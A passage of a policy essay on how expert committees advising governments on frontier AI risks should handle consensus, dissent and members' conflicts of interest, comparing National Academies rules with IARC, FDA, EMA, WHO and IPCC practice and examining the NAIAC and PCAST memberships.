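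In Bommasani's view, there was still no established process for forming scientific consensus on AI policy by 2025. He proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, start one. He was writing before the UN created its panel.

### Does consensus hide disagreement?

The IPCC's 2007 projection of sea-level rise is a good example for critics of consensus. It gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, which the authors thought they understood too poorly to quantify. The IPCC disclosed this omission, but readers remember a range more easily than a caveat. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that year, in *The Limits of Consensus*, that the emphasis on agreement had played down the uncertainty that governments most needed to explore.

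Andy Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, argued in *Keep It Complex* (2010) that pressing experts for a single answer hides the assumptions on which they differ. He wanted advisers to set out several answers and the conditions under which each holds. The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argued in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that demanding unanimity harms deliberation, and that a minority the others can't dismiss improves it.

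This could go wrong in the study of AI agents. Suppose nine of the twelve members think current tests work fairly well and three think they are nearly worthless. All twelve could sign the sentence "current tests have limitations". That sentence is true and would please a developer, but it wouldn't help the official who asked.

Requiring every author's approval makes this worse. A member who wants a weaker sentence can get it without persuading anyone, by withholding her approval until the others give way in order to finish. So one member with a conflict of interest can have much more influence than one vote in twelve.

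Recorded dissent is the obvious remedy when one member could weaken a committee's findings by objecting. Any member of an Academies committee may publish a dissenting opinion, so on a committee of twelve, eleven can state what they believe and the twelfth can explain why she disagrees. She loses most of her power to dilute the text, and readers can judge her reasons. But dissenting in public from eleven eminent colleagues is unpleasant, and many people would rather sign something vague. A chair who asks early for each member's view and reports the split would probably learn more than one who waits for somebody to object.

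Ranges help too, provided the committee doesn't hide disagreement by averaging its members' estimates. If nine members put the chance of a serious failure at 5 percent and three put it at 60 percent, the average is about 19 percent, which no member believes. The committee would do better to print both figures, with each group's reasons and the evidence that might change its mind.

Consensus can still be useful. Bommasani points out that seeking it doesn't mean claiming that researchers agree on everything. The climate committee's verdict was unanimous in tone and still strong, because the evidence was strong. And an official who receives only a careful list of differing views is no better off than she was after the forum. A committee on frontier AI should jointly state what its members agree on, without weakening it, and report the rest as disagreement.

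## The National Academies' conflict-of-interest rule, applied to AI researchers

A member of a findings committee who would gain from a weak conclusion can hold out for one, so the National Academies try to keep such people off the committee. The rules are in their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees*, which took effect on September 7, 2021. Its thresholds appear to be current, because the form that candidates fill in was revised in January 2025 and has the same dollar limit and exemption for research grants.

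### Which committees the policy covers

The policy covers committees that produce findings and expressly excludes forums and roundtables, so an engineer at Google could join an Academies forum on AI safety without answering questions about her salary and shares. If the forum led to a consensus study, she would have to answer those questions before she could join the study's committee.

The policy also doesn't cover committees that plan workshops. The National Academies' *Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* web page lists a separate policy for them, and the Academies class their work as non-advisory. This explains how employees of food companies could help plan the Food Forum's symposium. But planners choose who speaks, and a committee that issues findings may later rely on what those speakers said.

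The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defines a conflict for the boards that oversee the institution's work in almost the same words as for findings committees, but the remedy is milder. A board member with a conflict keeps her seat and sits out the decision, while a candidate for a findings committee with the same conflict normally can't join. The difference makes sense because a board makes many decisions, most of which won't affect a given member's shares. A findings committee answers one question, so a member who withdrew from it would have little left to do.

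### Which interests disqualify a candidate

Under the policy, the Academies should first consider whether committee members have the right expertise, a suitable range of perspectives and experience in different employment sectors. For an AI study, this would favour someone who has worked at a developer, but the next clause excludes that person if they still work there.

That clause turns on the words "directly and predictably". A candidate has a conflict if the committee's work could directly and predictably affect a financial interest of hers, or one that belongs to her spouse, domestic partner or dependent child. She also has a conflict if the work could affect an organisation's finances in this way and she has one of these current relationships with it:

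- a job or business partnership
- paid consulting or advisory work
- work as its representative or expert witness, paid or unpaid
- a post as officer, director or trustee, paid or unpaid
- research support, unless she won it on merit and it carries no restrictions on the research or on publishing the results.

The policy doesn't define "directly and predictably", but an example in the 2025 rules for oversight boards shows that an effect can be direct enough even if it takes two steps. In the example, a board is reviewing the plan for a study of a federal programme, and one member works for the contractor that runs the programme. She must sit out the review because a change to the plan could influence the study, which could then affect the contractor.

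By that standard, the hypothetical study of how well developers' tests work would easily qualify. A critical report could lead a regulator to demand better tests, which would cost developers money. A broader study is harder to judge. The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) allowed an aerospace company's employee to serve on a broad study of new space missions, because the company had only a general business interest in them. The current 2021 policy drops this example, but similar reasoning could let a developer's employee help write a report on which kinds of AI safety research the government should fund.

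In frontier AI, the narrow studies that the Academies are most likely to accept are also the most likely to affect particular companies, so the Academies must exclude the most experts from them.

Under the rule, a financial asset worth less than $15,000 doesn't count as a conflict, and neither do diversified mutual funds, but income of any amount does. A professor who earns $500 a year for advising a developer therefore has a conflict, while a colleague who owns $14,000 of its shares does not. One possible justification is that the adviser has a personal relationship with people at the company and the shareholder probably doesn't.

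The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, criticized the $15,000 limit soon after the policy took effect. It pointed out that a member could own up to $14,999.99 of shares in one company and the same amount in any number of others. A professor could thus own almost $90,000 of shares across six AI developers and have no conflict under the policy.

### When a conflict is "unavoidable"

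The Academies may appoint someone with a conflict only if they decide that it is unavoidable, meaning that they could not find anyone else who has the specific expertise, is available to serve and has no conflict. They must disclose the conflict when they form the committee, post it on their website and record it in the report. They do use the exception. Their report *Toward Equitable Innovation in Health and Medicine* (2023), for example, has an appendix for such disclosures.

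For frontier AI, how easily the Academies can justify an exception to the rule depends on how their staff describe the expertise they need. If they ask for someone who has tested unreleased frontier models, nearly everyone they find will work for a developer or depend on one for access, so an exception will be easy to justify. If they ask for someone who can tell a reliable test from an unreliable one, they can look in university statistics and psychology departments. The second description is probably enough for most seats, since developers' staff can explain their tests to the committee as witnesses.

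### What members must disclose

Some ties don't disqualify a member, but the Academies must still disclose them when they form the committee and again in the report. Most of these rules cover the previous five years. They apply to past jobs, past paid consulting, and past or current unpaid advice for any organisation whose finances the study could affect. They also apply to a member's work for organisations that have taken a public position on a central issue, a spouse's ties to affected companies, and the member's own publications and public statements on central issues.

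The list omits past shareholdings. A professor who sold $40,000 of a developer's shares the week before her appointment would have no conflict and, on a literal reading, nothing to disclose.

She might still come under a final clause, which covers any other information that the Academies believe could significantly affect how the public sees the committee. Their example is a member of a fuel-efficiency committee whose adult daughter is vice president for engineering at a carmaker. The clause is useful because no list of ties can be complete, but it relies on the Academies' judgement. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement, because the forms are confidential and the Academies keep them with the committee's records only until the project ends.

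The conflict-of-interest rule does not apply to people who give evidence to a committee. POGO found that one Academies report on drug prices drew heavily on a presentation by a Harvard professor without mentioning that drug companies partly funded the programme he led. An AI committee would face the same problem with academic witnesses, because readers may not know who funds a professor's laboratory, even though they can see when a witness works for a developer.

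Under a separate clause, a sponsor's employee, officer, director or trustee may serve only if she brings unique expertise or perspective, has no part in the sponsor's decisions about the subject and poses no real or apparent threat to the committee's independence. The law must also allow it. If a developer paid for the study, the conflict rule would normally exclude its employees anyway, so the sponsor clause matters more for a foundation that funds AI safety research. The clause doesn't cover the foundation's grantees, though a professor who relies on the foundation for her next grant may be as reluctant to displease it as an employee would be.

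### Eight candidates for an AI committee

The table applies the Academies' policy to eight invented candidates for the study of developers' tests, assuming no developer is paying for the study. "Not routinely" means only the final, discretionary clause could require disclosure.

| Candidate | Does the policy exclude her? | If she serves, must the Academies disclose the tie? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's employee | Yes | Yes, as an unavoidable conflict |
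| A professor with $10,000 of a developer's shares | No | Not routinely |
| A professor with $40,000 of a developer's shares | Yes | Yes, as an unavoidable conflict |
| A professor with an unrestricted, merit-based grant from a developer | No | Not routinely |
| An unpaid adviser to a developer | No | Yes |
| A former employee who keeps her shares | Yes, if they are worth $15,000 or more | Yes, including her old job if she left within five years |
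| The head of a non-profit evaluator with free access to a developer's models | Uncertain | Almost certainly |
| A public advocate of a pause in AI development | No, if she is open to changing her mind | Yes, if the issue is central to the study |

Either of the two professors with shares could see her eligibility change. If the share price rises by 60 percent during the study, the first professor's $10,000 of shares will be worth $16,000. Members must report changes promptly, so she might have to sell her shares or leave the committee before the study ends. The second professor can qualify at the start by selling her shares.

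The former employee has a similar choice, but hers may be harder. She could own far more than $15,000 of shares, and if the developer is private, she may not be able to sell them when she wants to. The policy also has no method for valuing such shares, or options she can't yet exercise. These difficulties are unfortunate, because former employees know how developers work and no longer answer to a manager there. If she sells, the Academies need only disclose her old job, and only until five years after she left.

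AI developers recruit academics, so a professor may also be about to become a developer's employee. The National Academies' 2003 policy treated a pending job application as a current interest, but the 2021 policy has no such provision. If a professor negotiated a job with a developer while drafting a chapter on its tests, only the discretionary clause would clearly apply.

Whether the unpaid adviser has a conflict depends partly on what counts as compensation. If the developer gives her shares for her advice, she is compensated and therefore has a conflict. If she sits on its board of directors, the policy excludes her even if she receives nothing. The policy doesn't define compensation, so it is less clear whether early access to a new model, given as thanks, would count. That access could be worth more to an AI researcher than a fee.

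The evaluator is the hardest case. Free access to the developer's models looks like research support because she needs them for her work, but the policy refers to support "for the individual", and the access goes to her organisation. POGO wanted the Academies to state explicitly that payments to an institution for a person's research also count, which suggests that the present wording is unclear.

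If access does count, the merit exemption would not protect her if a non-disclosure agreement let the developer hold back her results, because that restricts publication. The policy would then exclude her. Her own organisation may also have a stake, because it could gain income if the committee recommended that developers pay for independent tests, and the policy makes no exception for officers of non-profits. At a minimum, the Academies would almost certainly have to disclose her role, because an evaluator is likely to have taken a public position on how developers should test their models.

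The advocate of a pause has no financial interest, so she has no conflict under the policy, though the Academies might add a member who opposes a pause. Her speeches should still be disclosed because readers would want to know about them, even if they are arguably not "central" to a study of tests, since a person can favour a pause whether or not the tests work.

Disclosure might not end the argument about her. In April, the House Science Committee (2026) wrote to the Academies' president about members of a committee on extreme weather and climate change. It said their links to non-profits that support lawsuits over climate change raised "the appearance of impropriety and member bias". Under the 2021 policy, such links alone normally call for disclosure and balance. An AI committee that included a pause advocate would probably prompt a similar letter.

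### Does an unrestricted grant escape?

Suppose a developer awards a professor a $500,000 research grant through an open competition, doesn't control her research, and lets her publish whatever she finds. The conflict rule doesn't apply, because it exempts merit-based research support without restrictions. The rule on past ties has the same exemption, so she doesn't need to disclose the grant after it ends either. Another disclosure rule is relevant because the developer has surely taken a public position on its own tests, but that rule also exempts her grant. If she hasn't published anything that takes a position on the tests, only the discretionary clause could still apply.

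So the grant escapes both exclusion and routine disclosure. POGO warned that the wording could create "massive loopholes". It argued that a researcher who depends on a company's money has reason to keep the company happy, even if the money comes without conditions. The policy also doesn't specify who must judge the merit. Independent scientists would presumably qualify, but the developer's own managers might too.

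The 2003 policy was stricter in one respect. For studies related to government regulation, a grant from an affected company was a conflict if the committee's work could directly affect the grant itself, even if the company had no control over the research. The 2021 exemption contains no such condition.

There is a fair case for letting the professor serve. She can criticise the developer without breaking her agreement, and a ban on everyone with such a grant would exclude many academics. Neither reason applies to disclosure, which would not remove anyone from the committee. The Academies should be able to disclose a $500,000 grant in one line, especially when they would have to disclose unpaid advice to the same company.

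### How the earlier rules failed

Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies’ genetically engineered crop study*, checked how the Academies had applied their earlier rules to the 20-member committee that wrote a May 2016 report on genetically engineered crops. The report stated that the committee "did not identify any conflicts of interest among its members". Krimsky worked at Tufts University and Schwab at Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group.

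The two searched public sources for 2012 to 2016, including members' CVs, funding statements in journal articles, news stories and the US patent database. They looked for patents, shares, advisory posts, research funding, jobs and consulting related to the crops. They found that six of the 20 members had at least one of these ties. Five had received company research funding and five had patents or patent applications, which made ten conflicts in all. Every conflict involved an interest in promoting the technology, and the report disclosed none of them.

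The National Academies (2017) replied that all the committee's members had complied with the Academies' policy. They called it "unfair and disingenuous" for the critics to apply their own idea of a conflict. They also pointed out that the committee had reviewed about 1,000 publications and held three public meetings and 15 webinars. That is evidence of hard work, but it doesn't address the complaint about undisclosed ties.

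The critics' definition was broader than the Academies' in two ways, but neither explains much of the result. It covered the previous three years, while the 2003 policy covered only current interests. It also set no minimum for investments, while the Academies then ignored those below $10,000. Krimsky and Schwab reported no shareholdings by committee members, and five of the six members had patents or company funding while they served.

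The Academies could have made a better defence by pointing out that several of the patents belonged to universities or research foundations, and that the count included members who were only named as inventors. Some of those members may have earned royalties and others nothing. The 2003 policy also did not treat every company grant as a conflict. Each decision may have had a sound reason, but outsiders could not tell because the Academies kept their reviews confidential.

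The Academies can't easily claim they didn't know, because someone sent them a letter during the public comment period documenting the patents and funding of two of the six. The Academies told Krimsky and Schwab that they don't make comments about committee membership public. The members' own discussion of conflicts was probably a weak check too, because people who are about to work together for a year or more may be reluctant to call a colleague unfit.

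The Academies themselves had received up to $5 million each from Monsanto, DuPont and Dow, three leading companies in the field. The report listed the foundations and the government department that paid for the study but did not mention these gifts. The 2021 policy would not change this, because it covers the interests of members and not those of the institution.

Krimsky and Schwab did not show that any finding about the crops was wrong. An earlier review by the Center for Science in the Public Interest covered 21 Academies committees and found that at least 56 of 320 experts had industry ties from the previous five years, according to Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*. The review found no evidence that the ties had changed any conclusion. Merrill Goozner, who helped write it, asked whether the ties had made committees less bold. That would be very hard to detect, because published reports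 don't include the bolder statements a committee decided against.

According to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, in 2017 the Academies began to print conflict disclosures in their reports instead of only online, and applied the same rules to their staff. In February 2021 an Academies committee of 14 advised Congress not to make drug companies pay back the cost of medicine left over in oversized vials. The report disclosed two members' conflicts as unavoidable, but POGO found that it left out at least seven other members' current or past ties to drug companies. While serving on the committee, one of the seven was also paid $875 an hour as an expert witness for Merck, which sells drugs in such vials.

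The 2021 policy would deal with much of this. It lists expert witness work as a disqualifying relationship and requires disclosure of consulting from the past five years. It might do less about the crops committee. Patents count as financial interests, but perhaps only if they are worth at least $15,000. The report could omit the company grants if the members won them on merit and without restrictions.

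The six members with ties were also the committee's only experts in several subjects, including plant breeding and molecular biology. The Academies might therefore have called any conflicts unavoidable and disclosed them in the report, so that readers could decide how far to trust the chapters on those subjects. Because there are so few independent experts on frontier AI, the Academies may well have to choose between disclosing conflicts in this way and publishing another report that declares none.

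## How other review panels handle experts with conflicts

The National Academies either keep an expert with a conflict off a committee or, in exceptional cases, give her the same powers as the other members. Other bodies let the expert take part in a limited way, and they differ mainly in how much she may do.

### A restricted role at IARC

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, convenes working groups to judge how strong the evidence is that a chemical, a type of work or some other exposure can cause cancer. A company that makes a chemical under review has a large financial stake in the result, and its scientists may know things about the chemical that nobody else does.

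IARC (2019) created the role of "invited specialist" for experts who have "critical knowledge and experience" but whose conflicts of interest rule them out as members. Invited specialists join the discussions, but they can't chair a meeting, take part in the evaluation or draft any text that describes or interprets cancer data. They may help draft only the section on exposure, which covers matters such as how people use a chemical and how much of it reaches them. IARC invites only a few specialists, and only when a working group needs them.

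In the hypothetical study of developers' tests, an engineer who works for a developer could write the section on how her company runs its tests, but she could not write about, or help decide, whether the tests predict what agents do after release.

Observers have fewer rights than specialists. They speak only when the chair invites them, usually after the scientists have discussed the data, and IARC doesn't let them speak during the evaluation. They still have to disclose their ties. In IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018), the participant list includes Daniele Wikoff, an observer who worked for a consulting firm. According to her entry, the American Beverage Association had paid the firm to prepare comments and supported her travel to the meeting.

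Everyone who attends an IARC meeting, including IARC's own staff, declares interests before receiving an invitation. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names and a summary of their interests so that outsiders can report undeclared ties. The Academies publish short biographies instead at the same stage, so critics of their crops committee had to search patent databases themselves.

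IARC also lets a scientist who has studied the chemical under review sit in the working group, but someone unconnected with her study must write or review the summary of it and lead the discussion. An AI committee could copy this rule directly, because many of the independent people who understand tests of AI models have designed some.

IARC's groups also generally consider only publicly available evidence. A manufacturer that wants a group to consider its unpublished pesticide studies has to release enough detail for the group to judge their quality and check for selective reporting. This prevents a specialist from winning an argument with data only she has seen. The rule would be harder for a frontier AI committee to copy, because a committee that refused all confidential evidence would learn little about unreleased models.

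The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, thinks IARC is too strict. It says IARC "continues to relegate experts outside of academia or research institutes to observer status", apparently because IARC assumes such scientists have conflicts by nature (American Chemistry Council). IARC's rule concerns financial interests, and a chemist employed by a manufacturer has one in its product, even though an employer's name is a crude guide to a person's honesty.

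One could also object that the role is too generous, because a specialist's good argument could change the result as surely as a vote would. IARC's definition excludes specialists from "influencing" the evaluations, which is hard to reconcile with inviting them to speak. But the members at least know who is making the argument. And since IARC's consensus doesn't require unanimity, nobody can hold out for a weaker finding as easily as an author at the Academies can.

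### Recusal and waivers at the FDA

The FDA's advisory committees vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, though the agency makes the decision. A member with a conflict of interest usually takes no part in the matter, but if the FDA grants her a waiver, she can deliberate and vote like any other member.

The ban comes from section 208 of the federal criminal code. It bars government employees, including outside experts who serve for a few days a year, from taking part in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or employer. The agency can waive the ban for a member of an advisory committee by certifying in writing that "the need for the individual's services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest". A separate law requires the FDA to publish the type and size of the interest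 and its reasons for the waiver, normally at least 15 days before the meeting.

This test is easier to pass than the Academies' "unavoidable" conflict test, because the FDA only has to conclude that the expert is worth the risk. Congress capped the number of FDA waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012.

The federal rules are stricter about shares. They also ignore small holdings in listed companies, but they add up what a member owns across all the companies affected. The limit is $15,000 in total when specific companies are parties to the matter. When the matter affects an industry in general, the limit is $50,000 in total, with no more than $25,000 in any one company. The professor with almost $90,000 of shares across six developers, who passes the Academies' test, would exceed both limits.

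Many FDA committees have also had a nonvoting member who represents industry. In April 2025 the agency announced that it would stop appointing company employees as committee members wherever the law allowed. These employees could still attend and give their views alongside the public.

### Declarations at the European Medicines Agency, the WHO and the IPCC

The European Medicines Agency, whose committees advise on which medicines the European Union should authorise, relies heavily on public disclosure. EU law forbids its experts to have "financial or other interests in the pharmaceutical industry which could affect their impartiality". Experts declare their interests every year, and the agency posts the declarations on its website, where a journalist can look for a committee member's past consulting work for drug companies.

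The agency also grades interests as direct, such as jobs, consultancies and shares, or indirect, such as a company's grant to the expert's institution. A current job with a drug company keeps an expert off the committees. A weaker or older tie may only stop the expert from leading an assessment or voting on a particular product. The agency can still call an excluded person as an expert witness, who supplies information and answers questions but doesn't deliberate. This role resembles that of IARC's specialist, except that an expert witness can't draft anything.

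The World Health Organization (WHO) asks experts to declare their interests before each meeting, on the form that IARC also uses. They report jobs, consulting, research support, investments, patents and public positions. WHO staff then decide whether an expert can participate fully with her interest disclosed, must miss part of the meeting or the decision, or can't attend. The form defines a conflict as an interest that "could unduly influence the expert's position", and it includes the interests of the unit where she works. This wording would cover a developer's gift to a professor's laboratory, whereas the Academies' phrase about support "for the individual" may not.

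Declaring a conflict of interest to an organisation doesn't help outsiders judge its advice unless the declaration is published. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, a 2010 *BMJ* investigation by Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter, reported that some experts who had written WHO guidance on pandemic flu had done paid work for makers of flu drugs, which the guidance did not mention. The WHO had also kept secret the names of the committee members advising it on the 2009 pandemic. It denied that commercial interests had affected its decisions, but outsiders had little way to check.

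The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy until 2011, when governments adopted one. The InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, had recommended it after reviewing the IPCC's procedures. The policy covers any current interest that could "significantly impair the individual's objectivity" or give someone an unfair advantage. A strong opinion isn't a conflict if the author has nothing to gain from being right.

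The IPCC's leaders send their conflict-of-interest forms to a committee made up mostly of the IPCC's own elected leaders, with two legal experts from its parent organisations. Authors' forms go to the officers of their working group, who can refer hard cases to the committee. An author with a conflict she can't resolve may still write if her contribution is unique and the IPCC can manage the conflict, but the IPCC must then disclose the case publicly. The forms are confidential, so the public has to trust insiders to judge their colleagues.

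Experts may answer more fully if their declarations are confidential, since newspapers won't quote them. For an AI panel, though, the EMA's approach of publishing declarations seems better. Many of the relevant ties are already partly public, and a tie a journalist discovers does more damage than one the expert declared. The UN's AI panel, whose declarations the public can't see, has already had this problem.

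### Advisers who speak for an interest

US law also allows a person with an obvious conflict of interest to be a full voting member of an advisory committee, as long as she serves as somebody's representative.

An agency that wants an expert's own judgement usually appoints her as a "special government employee", someone who works for the government, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in a year. Section 208 then applies to her, and she normally files a financial disclosure form. An agency appoints a representative to speak for a group with a stake in the subject, such as farmers, trade unions or chip makers, so it doesn't expect her to be impartial. She isn't a government employee, so section 208 doesn't apply to her.

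If the council in the footbridge example gives the firm's engineer a seat marked "for the builder", the other members and anyone who reads the minutes know how to take what he says. If the council instead calls him an independent bridge expert but seats him under the rules for representatives, he doesn't go through the conflict check, and readers can't tell from his title that he speaks for the builder.

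In *Additional Guidance Could Help Agencies Better Ensure Independence and Balance* (2004), the US Government Accountability Office found that some departments appointed people as representatives even though they wanted them for their expertise, and so never examined their conflicts of interest.

Special status has its own weaknesses. In September 2025 two Democratic lawmakers wrote to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and a special government employee. According to Senator Warren's office (2025), they calculated that he had reached his 130th day on July 25 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. The two had introduced a bill under which waivers like those the White House gave Sacks would need approval from the government's ethics office, and his financial disclosure would be public.

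### The National AI Advisory Committee in 2024

Employees of AI developers sat on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advised the president on AI, and helped make its decisions. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), a paper on AI safety, lists the committee's 23 members as of May 2024. Eleven worked for companies. They included James Manyika, a senior vice president of Google and the committee's vice chair; Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic; and executives from Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Another member ran a software trade association, and six were professors.

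The committee heard from 15 outside experts, including staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the head of the Frontier Model Forum. Six members, four of them from companies, then helped prepare the paper, and a quorum of the full committee approved it. So people from developers were among both the witnesses and those who approved the findings. The paper lists each member's employer but not whether the member served as a special government employee or a representative, and it mentions no recusals.

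The committee's findings were mild. It found that AI safety has many facets, that the field needs more research and that testing methods should be diverse. It called the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative", a view that might have pleased developers, though the committee cited two professors for it. It recommended only that the government's AI Safety Institute take a broad view of safety and that the government pay for more research, and it made no recommendations for developers.

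This doesn't show that the company members softened anything. A committee of professors might have written much the same in early 2024, when there was less evidence about AI agents. But a reader who suspects softening can't rule it out. IARC's division of roles would have prevented much of that suspicion with little downside, because Manyika and Clark could still have told the committee everything they knew without approving the text.

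### The president's council on science and technology

The new White House task force has asked PCAST for a report on AI risks, and PCAST has an even greater share of members from companies. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, compared the first 13 appointees with earlier councils. Almost all of the 2026 appointees are current or former chief executives. In Trump's first term, only two of the 15 people who served were chief executives, and eight were university scientists. The other company members were heads of research or chief technology officers, as was usual under earlier presidents.

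The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) goes through their investments one by one. The group campaigns against corporate influence in government and its tone is hostile, but most of the ties it lists are ordinary business facts. The table draws on its account and Taylor's.

| Member | Main position | Tie to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | The firm has at least 125 AI investments, including a stake in OpenAI |
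| Sergey Brin | Cofounder of Google | Returned to Google in 2023 and works on its AI products |
| Safra Catz | Vice chair of Oracle | Oracle plans data centres with OpenAI |
| Michael Dell | Head of Dell Technologies | Dell sold $30 billion of AI servers in fiscal 2026 |
| Jacob DeWitte | Head of Oklo, a nuclear company | OpenAI's Sam Altman is a backer |
| Fred Ehrsam | Cofounder of Coinbase and the investment firm Paradigm | Paradigm invests in AI |
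| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman of Oracle | As for Catz |
| David Friedberg | Head of The Production Board, an investment firm | Many of its companies rely on AI |
| Jensen Huang | Head of Nvidia | Nvidia makes AI chips |
| John Martinis | Physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara | The group didn't profile him |
| Bob Mumgaard | Head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Google is an investor, and its parent company has agreed to buy power |
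| Lisa Su | Head of AMD | AMD makes AI chips |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Head of Meta | Meta develops frontier AI |

Even the two nuclear companies have financial links to developers or their leaders. Sacks, who co-chairs the council with the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, has left his post as AI adviser but still serves on the council, according to the Associated Press. The Revolving Door Project counts at least 449 AI investments in his disclosure. Altman and Elon Musk were not among the first appointees (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). So some members will assess risks from their competitors' models as well as their own.

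The rules these members serve under are less clear than their interests. The January 2025 executive order that re-established the council (Federal Register 2025) allows up to 24 members, all unpaid for this work. Those from outside the government are to be "distinguished individuals and representatives". The order has no conflict-of-interest clause, and it refers to the Federal Advisory Committee Act only "insofar as" the Act may apply. During Trump's first term, the council's charter explicitly classed outside members as special government employees (U.S. Department of Energy, *Advisory Committee Charter*, 2019). The 2025 order leaves their status unclear. The word "representatives" may be loose drafting, but it would also fit members to whom section 208 doesn't apply.

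If the members are special government employees, section 208 applies to them. At least nine are billionaires, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*, so many of their shareholdings will be far above any threshold. But the section covers only "particular matters", which must focus on specific companies or an identifiable class of them. A report on AI risks in general could count as broad policy and fall outside the section. That reading is easier to defend because the task force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

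The part of the report on model control and accountability is different because it could easily turn into advice about a handful of developers. A federal exemption would let an advisory committee member work on that part despite the interest that comes from her job, as long as the advice affected her employer only as one of a class. Zuckerberg's job at Meta might therefore not be an obstacle, but the exemption doesn't cover shares, so his stake in the company would require him to get a waiver or sit out that part. If he served as a representative, neither his job nor his stake would be an obstacle.

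The White House could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing each member's status, and any waivers, before the council starts writing. Under the order, it could also create technical advisory groups to give the council preliminary information, and these could include people who have tested frontier models. But this would reverse IARC's arrangement, because independent experts would supply the knowledge and people with large financial interests would draw the conclusions.

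### Do conflicts change votes?

The best evidence comes from the FDA, whose committees vote in public and for years had members' interests read into the record. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but only 1 percent of members were recused.

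The researchers could compare ties with votes on a particular drug for 76 of the meetings. People with some kinds of tie were roughly 10 to 20 percent more likely, in relative terms, to vote for the drug, but not every analysis found a link. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but it would not have changed which side had the majority at any meeting.

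That last result is less reassuring than it seems. Removing a member's vote from the count doesn't account for any influence she had on the others before they voted, and a committee that never heard her might have voted differently.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 people at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on that company's advisory board, but on no competitor's, had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50 percent chance of voting for the drug, members of these two groups would have chances of about 60 percent and 83 percent.

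Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. An AI committee comparing developers' models might therefore do better to choose professors who advise several developers over professors who advise one. This wouldn't help in deciding whether all developers should pay for independent tests, because the developers would want the same answer.

Neither study shows that money caused the votes. A company may choose advisers who already like its drug and would have voted for it anyway. Both studies also missed undisclosed ties and counted only votes by people whom the FDA had allowed to take part. If the agency had kept out those with the worst conflicts, the results would understate what happens without screening. Drug votes are also recorded as yes or no, while an AI committee that adopts its text by consensus leaves no individual votes to study, so a similar bias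 there could go unmeasured for years.

### Can disclosure make advice worse?

Most of these bodies rely on disclosure at some point. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) with students who estimated the value of coins in a jar. The students saw the jar briefly from a distance, and each received a suggestion from an adviser who had been able to study it up close.

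When the researchers paid advisers for accurate estimates, the advisers suggested about $16 on average. When the researchers instead paid advisers more for higher guesses by the estimators, without telling the estimators, the average suggestion rose to about $20. When they told the estimators about the payment, the average suggestion rose to about $24. The estimators who were told discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors than the estimators who weren't told, and their advisers earned more.

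The researchers suggested that advisers who disclose a conflict exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and may also feel freer to do so because they have given fair warning. A developer's engineer who opens with "I should say that I work for the company" may feel similarly free to exaggerate.

But this was a game between strangers for small sums, where nobody could contradict the adviser and he had no reputation to lose. On a findings committee, other experts can challenge an exaggerated claim, and the person who made it has to work with them afterwards. The estimators' mistake is probably more relevant to the public, since an ordinary reader of a disclosure statement doesn't know how much to discount the expert's advice.

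Disclosure may do more good when it comes early enough for people to change their interests. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers a choice between accepting a conflict and avoiding it. Those who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it, and so gave better advice. This was another experiment with simple incentives, but it supports asking candidates to declare their interests before appointment and telling them the declarations will be public. A professor who would have to publish her consulting contract with a developer might decide to end it before she joins the committee.

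## What developers' money can do to findings

A professor can end her consulting contract with a developer before she joins a committee, but developers may still have funded the research the committee reads. In the hypothetical study of developers' tests, all twelve members could be free of conflicts while most of the papers they read came from laboratories that developers fund. The committee and the institution that appoints it also need funding.

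A sponsor can influence findings without telling anyone what to conclude. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of the methods companies have used to influence science involve no fraud and no open breach of scientific norms. Anyone who wants to detect such influence therefore has to know what it would look like.

### How money can shape a result without dictating it

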